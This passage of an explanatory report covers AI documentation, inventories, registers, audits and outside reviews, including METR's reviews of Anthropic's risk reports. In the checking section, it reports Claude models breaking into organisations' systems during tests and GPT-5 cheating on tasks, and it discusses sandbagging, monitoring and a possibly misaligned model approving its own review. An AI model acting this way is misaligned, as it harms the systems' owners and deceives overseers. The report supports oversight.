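Brookings published the most widely cited measure of compliance on 15 April 2026. It found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some required information on safeguards. Brookings counted a safeguard as missing if the agency had marked it "in process" for a system already in operation. That is reasonable, because agencies are supposed to complete the testing and the impact assessment before deployment.

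The measure is also strict because one gap was enough to put a use among the 85%. A use that lacked only an appeals process counted the same as one with nine empty fields. An empty field also does not prove that the agency skipped the work. Few entries were complete, but the figure does not measure how many systems were running without safeguards.

The Brookings analysis also seems to miss most of the VA's update. If Brookings had counted the VA's 90 deployed uses as complete, they would have made up less than 15% of all deployed high-impact uses, so there would have to be more than 600 of those. The whole inventory has only 445 high-impact uses, including pilots. Either Brookings used data from before the update, in which case the share of incomplete entries fell considerably in April, or many of the VA's answers were still "in process", in which case the VA had filled in the form without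 finishing the work.

### Homeland Security's revisions

DHS updated its inventory in July, three months late. The updated version lists more than 50 high-impact uses, many of them in immigration and border enforcement. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compares the new entries with those from January.

Some of the changes gave the public more information. DHS reclassified a Transportation Security Administration screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards. It also published a full entry for ICE's translation software, including the vendor and the risks. However, that entry gave a starting date of June 2025, so ICE had been using the software in immigration interviews for about a year before the inventory listed it as deployed.

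Other changes removed information. CBP downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and erased the details of its safeguards. ICE moved a licence plate reader back to the pilot stage, although DHS had reported that it became operational in September 2025. It then deleted the safeguard fields, which had all been marked "in-progress". DHS also deleted the entry for an assistant that sorts travellers' questions, without giving a reason. The downgrade is the clearest problem because M-25-21 requires agencies to publish their justification when they decide that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact.

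ICE retired two high-impact tools. One, dating from 2019, scored immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. The other screened résumés and had been in use only since January. DHS did not explain either decision. The deadline may have contributed, but ICE may also have found that the tools did not work well.

Yearly reporting also means that a system can be in use for months before it is listed. In January 2026, DHS first listed Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph a person and search government records for a match. Agents had been using it since May 2025, and the news site 404 Media had already revealed it, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. OMB encourages agencies to update their public inventories throughout the year but does not generally require it.

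A new internal DHS directive on AI took effect in September. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the chief AI officer can waive any of the directive's requirements, including its ban on improper large-scale surveillance. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that such a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and has no expiry date. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so it formally cannot override the seven practices in M-25-21. Waivers pose a greater risk to DHS's own prohibitions, which are protected only where another law or policy covers the same conduct.

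Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) conclude in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards. Their criticism depends partly on the inventory itself. DHS has to publish entries in a fixed format, so outsiders could compare two versions and see which safeguards had disappeared.

### Registers in Britain, the Netherlands and the EU

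Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template in which public bodies describe an algorithmic tool, its purpose and its risks. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with people directly. This is broader than the American "principal basis" test and closer to the one Friedler prefers. The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in February 2024, though by policy, not statute. That November, the *Guardian* reported that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since the requirement began. Departments soon began to publish more records, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 in January 2025.

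The Dutch algorithm register, which includes simple rule-based algorithms as well as AI, opened in December 2022 as a voluntary scheme. Public bodies had a strong reason to support it, because the tax authority had used an algorithm in wrongly accusing thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, a scandal that helped bring down the government in 2021. In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit published a survey of central government that found 433 AI systems. Only about 5% of the systems were in the register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of them.

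Unlike the American reviews, the Dutch audit provides an independent list of systems to compare with the register. Brookings and FedScoop could find gaps in the entries that agencies had published, but they could not tell how many uses had no entry. GAO's discovery of SBA's internal list shows that such uses exist.

Registration in the EU's database of high-risk systems will be required by law, but nobody can judge the database's coverage until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. It will include products sold to private companies, which none of the government inventories do. It will also show the public less about policing and borders, because the AI Act puts entries on law enforcement, migration and border control in a non-public section. The public DHS inventory lists Mobile Fortify, for example, but the public part of the EU database would not list a similar app for European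 border guards.

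## Documents required by buyers, standards and sector regulators

A company that no AI law covers may still have to document its system to sell it. Buyers can require documentation as a condition of purchase, standards set out what a well-run organisation should record, and regulators in fields such as health and banking have required documentation for predictive models for years. These requirements are easier to withdraw than a law, and in 2026 American regulators removed one important set and loosened another.

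### What US agencies request when they buy a language model

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025) requires federal agencies to request documents from anyone who sells them a large language model. The memorandum carries out President Trump's executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the models agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral.

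Agencies must request four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy, a card describing the model, system or data, guides for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the two principles. One type of card is enough, since OMB notes that vendors rarely produce all three. OMB says cards often summarise the training process, risks and test scores, but it does not specify what a card must contain. A vendor could therefore supply a card with no results on political bias, which the agency has to judge.

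An agency that needs more can ask for the vendor's own bias tests and methods, the standing instructions that shape the model's answers, and the kinds of output its filters block. It can also ask whether any training took place abroad and whether the vendor changed the model to comply with a foreign government's rules. OMB tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights.

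The largest developers can meet the basic request with little extra work, because they already publish system cards. Agencies often buy models through resellers or as part of other software, and those suppliers could find the request harder to meet. If a federal agency bought Norvale's hiring tool, the agency would have to request information about the language model underneath. OMB acknowledges that what an intermediary such as Norvale can provide depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

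OMB wants agencies to write the relevant requirements into contracts as conditions of eligibility and payment. An agency could then end the contract of a vendor that refused to correct a violation. For a company with large federal contracts, losing one could be a bigger threat than the $1 million maximum penalty under California's SB 53.

The memorandum does not apply to national security systems. Agencies do not have to demand documents for models they obtain free under an open-source licence, though they should check such models before using them. They should add the requirements to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

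Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) issued an acquisition letter on the memorandum in May. The memorandum does not require agencies to publish their new policies or the cards they receive, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many vendors have supplied cards or whether any agency has rejected a poor one.

Its purpose is also narrow. A model could be politically neutral and still rank older job applicants unfairly. But OMB lets agencies use the same documents more broadly when they compare bids, if they say so in the call for bids. An agency buying a hiring tool could then give credit for test results by age group.

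### Questionnaires and contract clauses

Private buyers can demand whatever a vendor will agree to. They commonly send a questionnaire before purchase, asking what data the developer used, how it tested the system and what happens to customers' information. The vendor may answer some questions by attaching its model card.

A buyer can rely more on the answers if the contract refers to them. A company can change a model card on its website at any time, but if the contract lists the card's error rates as promises, a false figure may entitle the buyer to compensation or let it cancel the contract. For example, the furniture chain that uses Norvale's tool could use its contract to require Norvale to report error rates for each age group, repeat the tests before every update and let the chain run trial applications of its own.

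A chain with hundreds of shops might get those terms, but a single shop would probably have to accept Norvale's standard contract. Only the two companies would see the results, so an applicant whom the tool ranked low would learn nothing from them.

Buyers can also learn from a system's record in use, which a card written at release cannot contain. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, uses AI vendors in a six-state pilot of advance approval for certain treatments. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes pilot records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In the first three months, Medicare's managers sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials.

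In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinician review, so clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. Some of that difference may be intended, if the software passes every doubtful case to a person. But the vendors earn part of the savings from denials, so Medicare has good reason to keep such figures and compare them with what each vendor promised.

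### What ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework ask for

A buyer that cannot examine a supplier's records may ask for a certificate instead. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation runs its AI work.

The organisation must define which of its activities the system covers and adopt an AI policy. It must keep records of its risk assessments and its assessments of how its AI may affect people and society, as well as evidence of internal audits and management reviews. An annex lists controls, such as recording where data came from and giving users information about an AI system. In a "statement of applicability", the organisation says which controls it uses and justifies leaving out the others.

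An outside certification body then audits the organisation. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. The auditor looks for evidence that the organisation has and follows the required procedures, but does not certify that any particular AI system is safe or accurate.

Suppose Norvale's procedure requires staff to test each version of the hiring tool by age group and a manager to approve the results. The auditor finds a test report and a signature for every version. Norvale can keep its certificate even if the reports show that the tool misjudges 30% of older applicants, as long as the manager considered the figure and Norvale followed its own rules for accepting risk. An auditor might question those rules, but the standard sets no maximum error rate.

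Unlike a model card, the certificate still shows that an outsider has seen evidence of testing and of someone responsible for it. But the buyer should check the certificate's scope, because a company can certify one department or product line and leave out the one that makes the tool on sale.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and offers no certification. Its first edition, from January 2023, groups an organisation's tasks under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "govern", the organisation should keep an inventory of its AI systems. Under "map", it should write down what each system is for, what it cannot do and how people will oversee it. "Measure" covers test methods and results, along with any risks the organisation could not measure. "Manage" includes recording the risks that remain for buyers and users after mitigation.

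Together these records would contain most of what goes into a model card, an impact assessment and an inventory. But the framework does not prescribe a form for any of them, and a company can announce that it follows the framework without showing anyone its records, so a buyer learns little from the announcement alone. The buyer could ask for one item, such as the list of risks the company could not measure, which is hard to produce convincingly without having done the work.

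### A model card inside hospital software

American health regulators went further and required software developers to show a standard set of facts about their predictive tools, such as alerts that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies electronic health record software. Since January 2025, the HTI-1 rule has required certified software that offers a predictive tool to give users these facts as 31 "source attributes".

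The attributes include who built and funded the tool, the patients it is meant for, its known risks, the data behind it, how well it performs, and how the developer validated it and will maintain it. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label. Developers also had to manage the risks of their tools.

ONC's power comes mainly from purchasing, and few other rules on AI documentation could reach so much of an industry. Hospitals must use certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, so developers have a strong reason to get certified (National Law Review, *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*). In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified record system (Legal 500, *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward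 Course*, 2026).

The rule also influenced how hospitals chose tools. *ONC HTI-1*, part of an online handbook on clinical AI, lists the source attributes as required on its checklist for new tools. It also says the rule led several major medical centres to adopt the model card format. The Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, designed a voluntary model card that developers could use to meet the HTI-1 requirements.

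#### The decision to remove it

In December 2025, less than a year after developers had to start complying, ONC proposed to remove the requirement as part of HTI-5, a wider cut in certification rules. ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the whole proposal, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the rules on predictive tools as they were.

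ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026. It had planned to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria but removed only 14, and it kept the privacy and security criteria that the hospital association had also defended. It went ahead with its plan to drop the model cards. The requirements to show source attributes and manage the risks of predictive tools both end on 28 December 2026.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also said that algorithm safety fell under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

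The argument about clinicians is plausible, because a doctor who receives a sepsis alert at night has to look at the patient rather than read about the training data. But National Law Review reports that ONC relied on developers' accounts of clinicians' use of the cards, and developers bear the cost of producing them. Nonalgorithmic adds that most commenters on the cards opposed removing them, and that some pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who choose, approve and monitor tools. A committee might open a card just once, before buying a tool for an entire hospital, and figures on daily use would hardly reflect that.

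Relying on the FDA also leaves a gap, because many tools built into health records fall outside its review of medical devices. According to Nonalgorithmic, the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal rule left for those tools. That rule can give a hospital a reason to ask how a tool performs for different groups, but it does not give the hospital a standard set of answers from the developer.

HHS estimates that HTI-5 as a whole will save more than $1.5 billion. ONC assumes that developers will invest their savings in new technology instead of lowering prices, so hospitals that now have to investigate tools themselves probably won't recover the cost through cheaper software. Some commenters feared that developers would charge extra for features the rules had required. ONC replied that customers were probably already paying for those features, and that separate prices would at least show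 them how much.

Hospitals can still ask for the same 31 facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and require a new set with each update. They can use the Coalition for Health AI's card as a ready-made form. Developers may also leave the existing displays in place, since HTI-5 does not require them to remove anything. Small hospitals with no AI committee and little influence over a national software company are the most likely to lose out. Under HTI-1, they received the same information as a large teaching hospital without negotiating for it.

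Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that ONC might revisit AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, which it could propose before the end of 2026. It is unclear whether the rule would include any new disclosure requirements.

### Bank model files

Banks were documenting predictive models long before the first model card. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), two of the main US bank supervisors, issued guidance on "model risk", the danger of losing money or making bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve's version was known as SR 11-7. A third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted the guidance in 2017.

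The guidance called for an inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired. Each model needed documentation clear enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked, what assumptions it relied on and where it might fail. People who had not built the model then had to validate it.

The current guidance still divides validation into three parts. Reviewers first examine whether the design, data and assumptions suit the model's purpose. Once the bank is using the model, they monitor whether changes in customers, products or markets have made it less reliable. They also compare its predictions with what happened.

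The OCC (2011) said that one purpose of documentation was to track recommendations, responses and exceptions. Suppose a bank's model predicts that 400 of 20,000 new borrowers will default within a year, and 700 do. The validators record the gap and recommend a correction. The model's owner then has to recalibrate the model, limit its use or explain why the error is acceptable. The file shows who made the recommendation, how the owner responded and whether the bank allowed an exception. The OCC also made internal auditors responsible for verifying that staff followed the bank's policies.

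A bank's file differs from a model card in that other people have to act on it. Supervisors also inspect banks regularly and can ask to see it. The 2011 guidance was never a law, yet it led banks to invest heavily in documentation and validation, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Banks also had their own reason to invest, since a model that underestimates defaults loses them money. Similar guidance might work less well for hiring tools, because when a tool rejects good applicants over fifty, much of the harm falls on people outside the company.

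#### The 2026 replacement

The three supervisors replaced the guidance on 17 April 2026. Orrick's comparison shows how much they loosened it.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it is mainly meant for | Assets of $1 billion or more | Assets of more than $30 billion |
| What counts as a model | Methods that turn data into estimates, including ones based on mathematical theories | Complex methods based on statistical, economic or financial theories; excludes simple spreadsheets and rule-based software |
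| Generative AI and AI agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Independence of validators | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority | Quality depends on the rigour of the review, not on the organisation chart |
| Internal audit | A list of specific tasks | A general role in judging whether practices are rigorous and effective |

The new text says much less about records. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes a comprehensive model inventory as "common industry practice" and says that adequate documentation helps a bank manage its risks. After 15 years, supervisors could assume that banks would keep up their inventories by custom. That may be true of large banks, which have already built the systems and employ specialists to run them. A bank that grows past $30 billion in a few years will have had less pressure to start one.

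The guidance also states that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or a violation of law. The supervisors' general rules on guidance already contained this principle, but banks had complained that examiners applied the old guidance more rigidly than intended, especially to small banks. In 2025, the OCC clarified that it did not require community banks to validate their models every year, according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

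The case for a lighter approach is strongest for such banks, because a local lender with a few simple models gains little from a yearly validation report written mainly for an examiner. The new guidance lets a bank class a model as immaterial and then only identify it and monitor its performance. As with Canada's questionnaire, the risk is that the bank makes this judgement itself.

Leaving out generative AI is harder to justify. The supervisors say the technology is new and changing fast, which would also be a reason to want good records of it. The new guidance covers a bank's conventional credit-scoring model but not a language model that summarises loan applications for the officer who decides on them. The bank should still choose suitable controls for the language model under its general risk management, but it has no specific guidance on what to record or how to validate the model. In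 April, the supervisors said they planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

Banks also buy many of their models, so the guidance has some influence over software companies. The Federal Reserve accepts that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but it still expects a bank to understand the design, development data and performance of a model it buys, and to check the results in use. A vendor that wants large banks as customers therefore has to give their validators enough information to do this, or let them test the model thoroughly. A bank that wants the same information about generative AI has to get it through its own contract.

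## Who checks the documents, and what they find

A large bank's model file has to satisfy a validator who did not build the model, but most AI documents never get such a review. When Norvale sends a customer the model card for its hiring tool, the customer may conclude that the card exists, is complete, is accurate and still describes the tool on sale. These are four separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

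### The evidence each claim needs

Anyone can confirm that a card exists by opening it, but checking that every system has one requires a list of systems that does not come from the card writers. Reviewers of the US federal inventories, for example, could count blank fields but not the AI uses that agencies had failed to list.

A checker can find missing sections by comparing a card with a template, but this will not reveal results that the developer left out. Suppose a developer ran six tests and reported only the five that went well. Every section of the card would be filled in and every figure would be correct, and only the developer's internal test log would show the sixth test.

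To confirm accuracy, someone has to repeat the test or examine the original results, and a small repeat may be inconclusive. If Norvale's card gives an error rate of 9% for applicants over fifty and a customer finds 14 errors among 100 such applicants, the card could still be right. A tool with a true error rate of 9% would make 14 or more errors in about 6% of such trials. If the customer found 140 errors among 1,000 applicants, chance would not plausibly explain the difference. The customer also has to run the test the same way as the original. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's warning that safety scores can change with details such as whether questions are multiple-choice and how the answer options are arranged.

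An accurate card goes out of date when the developer changes the system. A checker needs the exact version tested, the version in use and a record of the changes between them to know whether the card still applies. METR, an evaluation group that contributes to Anthropic's system cards, considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than a single check at each release (METR, 2026). These assessments can also cover models that staff use but the company has not released.

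### Forms of checking

| Form | What the checker can see | Who pays | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Potentially everything | Developer | Usually nothing |
| Outside testing before release | The model, and whatever else the developer provides | Developer, donors or government | The tester's report, or a summary in the system card |
| Review of the developer's argument | The full report, sometimes with internal data and staff interviews | Donors, in METR's case | The review, sometimes with redactions |
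| Legally required audit | What the law entitles the auditor to see | The audited company | A summary or redacted report |
| Regulator's inspection | What the regulator can legally demand | Mostly the public | Often nothing unless the regulator acts |
| Technical attestation | Signed proofs about the model, data or test | Developer | The proofs, if the developer attaches them to the card |

#### Internal review

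Employees can see the most, but they work for the company whose document they are checking. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that Anthropic's models would take harmful actions on their own as very low but not negligible. Anthropic published it with one review by two other employees and another by METR. The company's August 2026 risk report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude may be good at spotting gaps in an argument, but its approval is weak evidence that Claude is safe, because a misaligned model would have a reason to approve.

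Internal reviewers can also lack the right experience. David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports on 12 major launches, resigned in October 2026. In his resignation essay, which Mowshowitz quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there who had worked on aircraft or nuclear reactor safety.

Preparing for an outside reviewer can expose what an internal search missed. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and announced in July 2026 that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems. The announcement was accurate about those three incidents but incomplete. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff assembling material for METR in August found more transcripts, which showed a fourth break-in that had happened in January.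 The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

#### Outside testing and reviews of an argument

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the outside evaluator METR tested whether the model could pose a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that, because a low score might mean only that the model was hiding its abilities, the group had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning. This suggested that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose but had cheated on many tasks. The evaluation also relied partly on OpenAI's own answers to a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

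Other reviews examine the developer's case for why a model is safe. When METR (2025) reviewed the pilot sabotage report, Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts and answered questions in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions. When METR (2026) later reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6, it saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public text and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

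In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. METR has the highest level. Anthropic can redact narrowly defined information at the upper two levels, but evaluators can object publicly. Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

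Payment affects a checker's independence. METR relies on donations and takes no fee from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm, for its evaluation work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that other evaluators have argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

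Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic's fees, but it has a partnership with Anthropic to protect. METR has no such partnership, but it studies the most advanced models and cannot do much of that work if their developers deny it access.

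#### Audits and inspections

A voluntary evaluator has to accept the developer's terms or decline the work. A legally required auditor has guaranteed access, but the company it audits usually still pays its fee, as in Illinois from 2028. In the EU, providers of high-risk systems mostly carry out the conformity assessment themselves.

Regulators are in the strongest position to check documents because they can demand them without the company's consent and do not need its business. The EU's AI Office can also evaluate a general-purpose model directly. But a regulator has to choose which of many companies to investigate, and it may never publish what it learns about those it does not investigate.

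#### Proofs from secure hardware

*Laminator* (2024) proposes a way to check parts of a model card without trusting the developer or repeating its tests. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that shields the code and data inside it from the rest of the computer. The hardware can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software ran there. *Laminator* extends attestation to properties of a model, such as its test score.

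Norvale could run its age-group test inside the protected area. The hardware would sign a statement linking the result to the model and test data, and Norvale would send the statement to customers along with certificates from the hardware's manufacturer. A customer's software would check the signature against the certificates. If Norvale had changed 30% to 3% in the card, the figure would no longer match the signed statement. The prototype runs on Intel's SGX, but the design can use other hardware.

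An attestation can also help with outdated cards, because a customer could check whether the model in use is the one that produced the result. But it cannot show that Norvale chose suitable test data, and Norvale could run the test on ten datasets and publish only the best result, with a genuine signature. No hardware can certify a paragraph on intended uses or possible harms, so the method suits the numerical parts of a card far better than the rest.

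### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote for METR, is the clearest published example of what a reviewer can add. Published on 20 October 2026, it assesses the conclusion in Anthropic's August risk report that, as of July, the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

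Anthropic claimed that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that severe misalignment it had not detected was either very unlikely or, if limited to certain situations, unlikely to do much harm. It also claimed that if a model did turn out to be misaligned in some situations, its safeguards, which include software that monitors what models do inside the company, would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic was less confident about a model that was misaligned in every situation, and rated successful prevention only "somewhat likely".

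The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but did neither. Its comments led to small changes in wording and method but did not alter any conclusion.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

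The difference in reasons matters for the next model, because risk that is low thanks to training and monitoring may stay low as models improve, while the argument that models are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe weakens with each more capable model. Anthropic had already released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 by the time the review came out, so the reviewers' agreement did not automatically cover the models customers were using.

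The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report could not have corrected for the missing examples. Companies may have good reasons to hide weaknesses in their monitoring, since a person or a model could exploit them, but hiding them makes the safeguards look better than they are.

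Greater access can reduce how much a reviewer is able to publish. METR's next two reports, both from 5 November, drew on extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers got METR's main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

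Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended those redactions. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help rivals go faster and so increase the danger. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His argument is reasonable for training methods, but it would not justify hiding the conclusions, which METR could publish freely.

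Reviewers don't always agree with the company's conclusion either. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text. But nobody had to commission these reviews. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up to oversee the company's mission, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*.

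In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies do not yet make standardised claims about loss of control that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. Unlike an accountant checking whether a balance sheet adds up, METR's reviewers had to judge how much eight uncertain claims supported one another, and another competent group might have reached a different answer. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence so that more people can weigh it.

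### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 5 July 2023, covers an area where checking is easier: automated tools that employers use to choose candidates for jobs or promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

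The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 34% of women, the ratio for women is 0.85. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The ratio does not measure accuracy, and the audit does not have to cover age or disability, so Norvale's tool could do well on the audit while misjudging 30% of applicants over fifty.

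*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let auditors decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers may leave out historical data, such as data from a particular period, if they disclose the choice. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, drew on published audits to build compliance software for Eticas, an auditing company. They found problems with the reliability of the data, the demographic groups covered and the choice of measures.

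In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested whether the documents existed at all by having 155 students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers as an applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used an automated tool. Others may have decided that theirs was exempt, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other factors. An employer that ranks applicants with Norvale's tool but says its recruiters give more weight to their own reading of each application could conclude that it has nothing to publish, and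 it does not have to publish its reasoning. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues called "null compliance".

The same discretion may explain why nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. An employer that got a bad result could stop using the tool, or decide that the law did not cover it, and not publish the result. It is also possible that the tools really did treat the groups similarly.

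An outsider could not resolve this, but the city could ask an employer how it uses a tool. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit by the New York State Comptroller's office (2025), examined how well the city had done so. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the state auditors called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, operators misdirected 75% of the calls.

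The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These were not proven violations, but the gap is too large to explain by borderline cases alone. Complaints were also a poor way to find violations, because an applicant who receives no notice has little reason to suspect that a tool was involved.

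### Whether penalties for false statements are enough

One option is to let companies check their own documents and punish them if they lie. The developer knows its system best and can report on it quickly, without handing trade secrets to outsiders. Employees who know that a statement is false can report it, and a regulator or a customer's lawyer can later demand the records behind it. Companies sometimes report against their own interests, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they disclosed that their models had broken out of tests. Compulsory audits also cost money and can give buyers false confidence if the auditor checks only procedures.

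This approach works best for claims that users would quickly find to be false, such as a model's licence or the languages it supports. It works less well for claims that only the developer can check, because a penalty deters a company only if someone is likely to discover the lie. If a company thinks it has a 5% chance of being caught, California's maximum penalty of $1 million has an expected cost of $50,000. At the same odds, the EU's maximum for a company with €20 billion in turnover has an expected cost of €30 million. Damage to the company's reputation adds to both figures, but it also depends on discovery.

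A penalty for false statements also does not address honest statements that are poorly supported. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about misalignment and did not accuse it of lying, but the evidence could not support as much confidence as a reader might place in that conclusion. Such a penalty does not apply to an employer in New York that decides it is exempt and says nothing, either.

The "trust but verify" approach that Singer and his co-authors defend combines self-reporting with government checks. A regulator could check only a random sample, perhaps one document in twenty, by comparing the test results with the developer's original records. Companies could not then predict which documents would be examined. Arguments about catastrophic risk need closer review, by people whom the company cannot veto and who can tell readers what kind of evidence the company made them leave out.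 For a law like New York City's, the cheapest improvement would be to require employers that use a hiring tool but consider themselves exempt to publish a short statement saying why.

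## Whether the documents change decisions

An accurate document can still make no difference if nobody acts on it. Suppose a company's model card correctly reports that its hiring tool misjudges 30% of applicants over fifty. The company's engineers might notice the problem while writing the card and retrain the model, or a manager might refuse to approve the release. A customer might choose another tool, a rejected applicant might use the figure in court, or bad publicity might force the company to act.

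Even when someone acts, it is hard to show that the card was the reason. Norvale's engineers would know about the 30% from their own test even without a card. To measure the card's effect, researchers would have to compare similar cases with and without one, and few have done so.

### Engineers who read and write them

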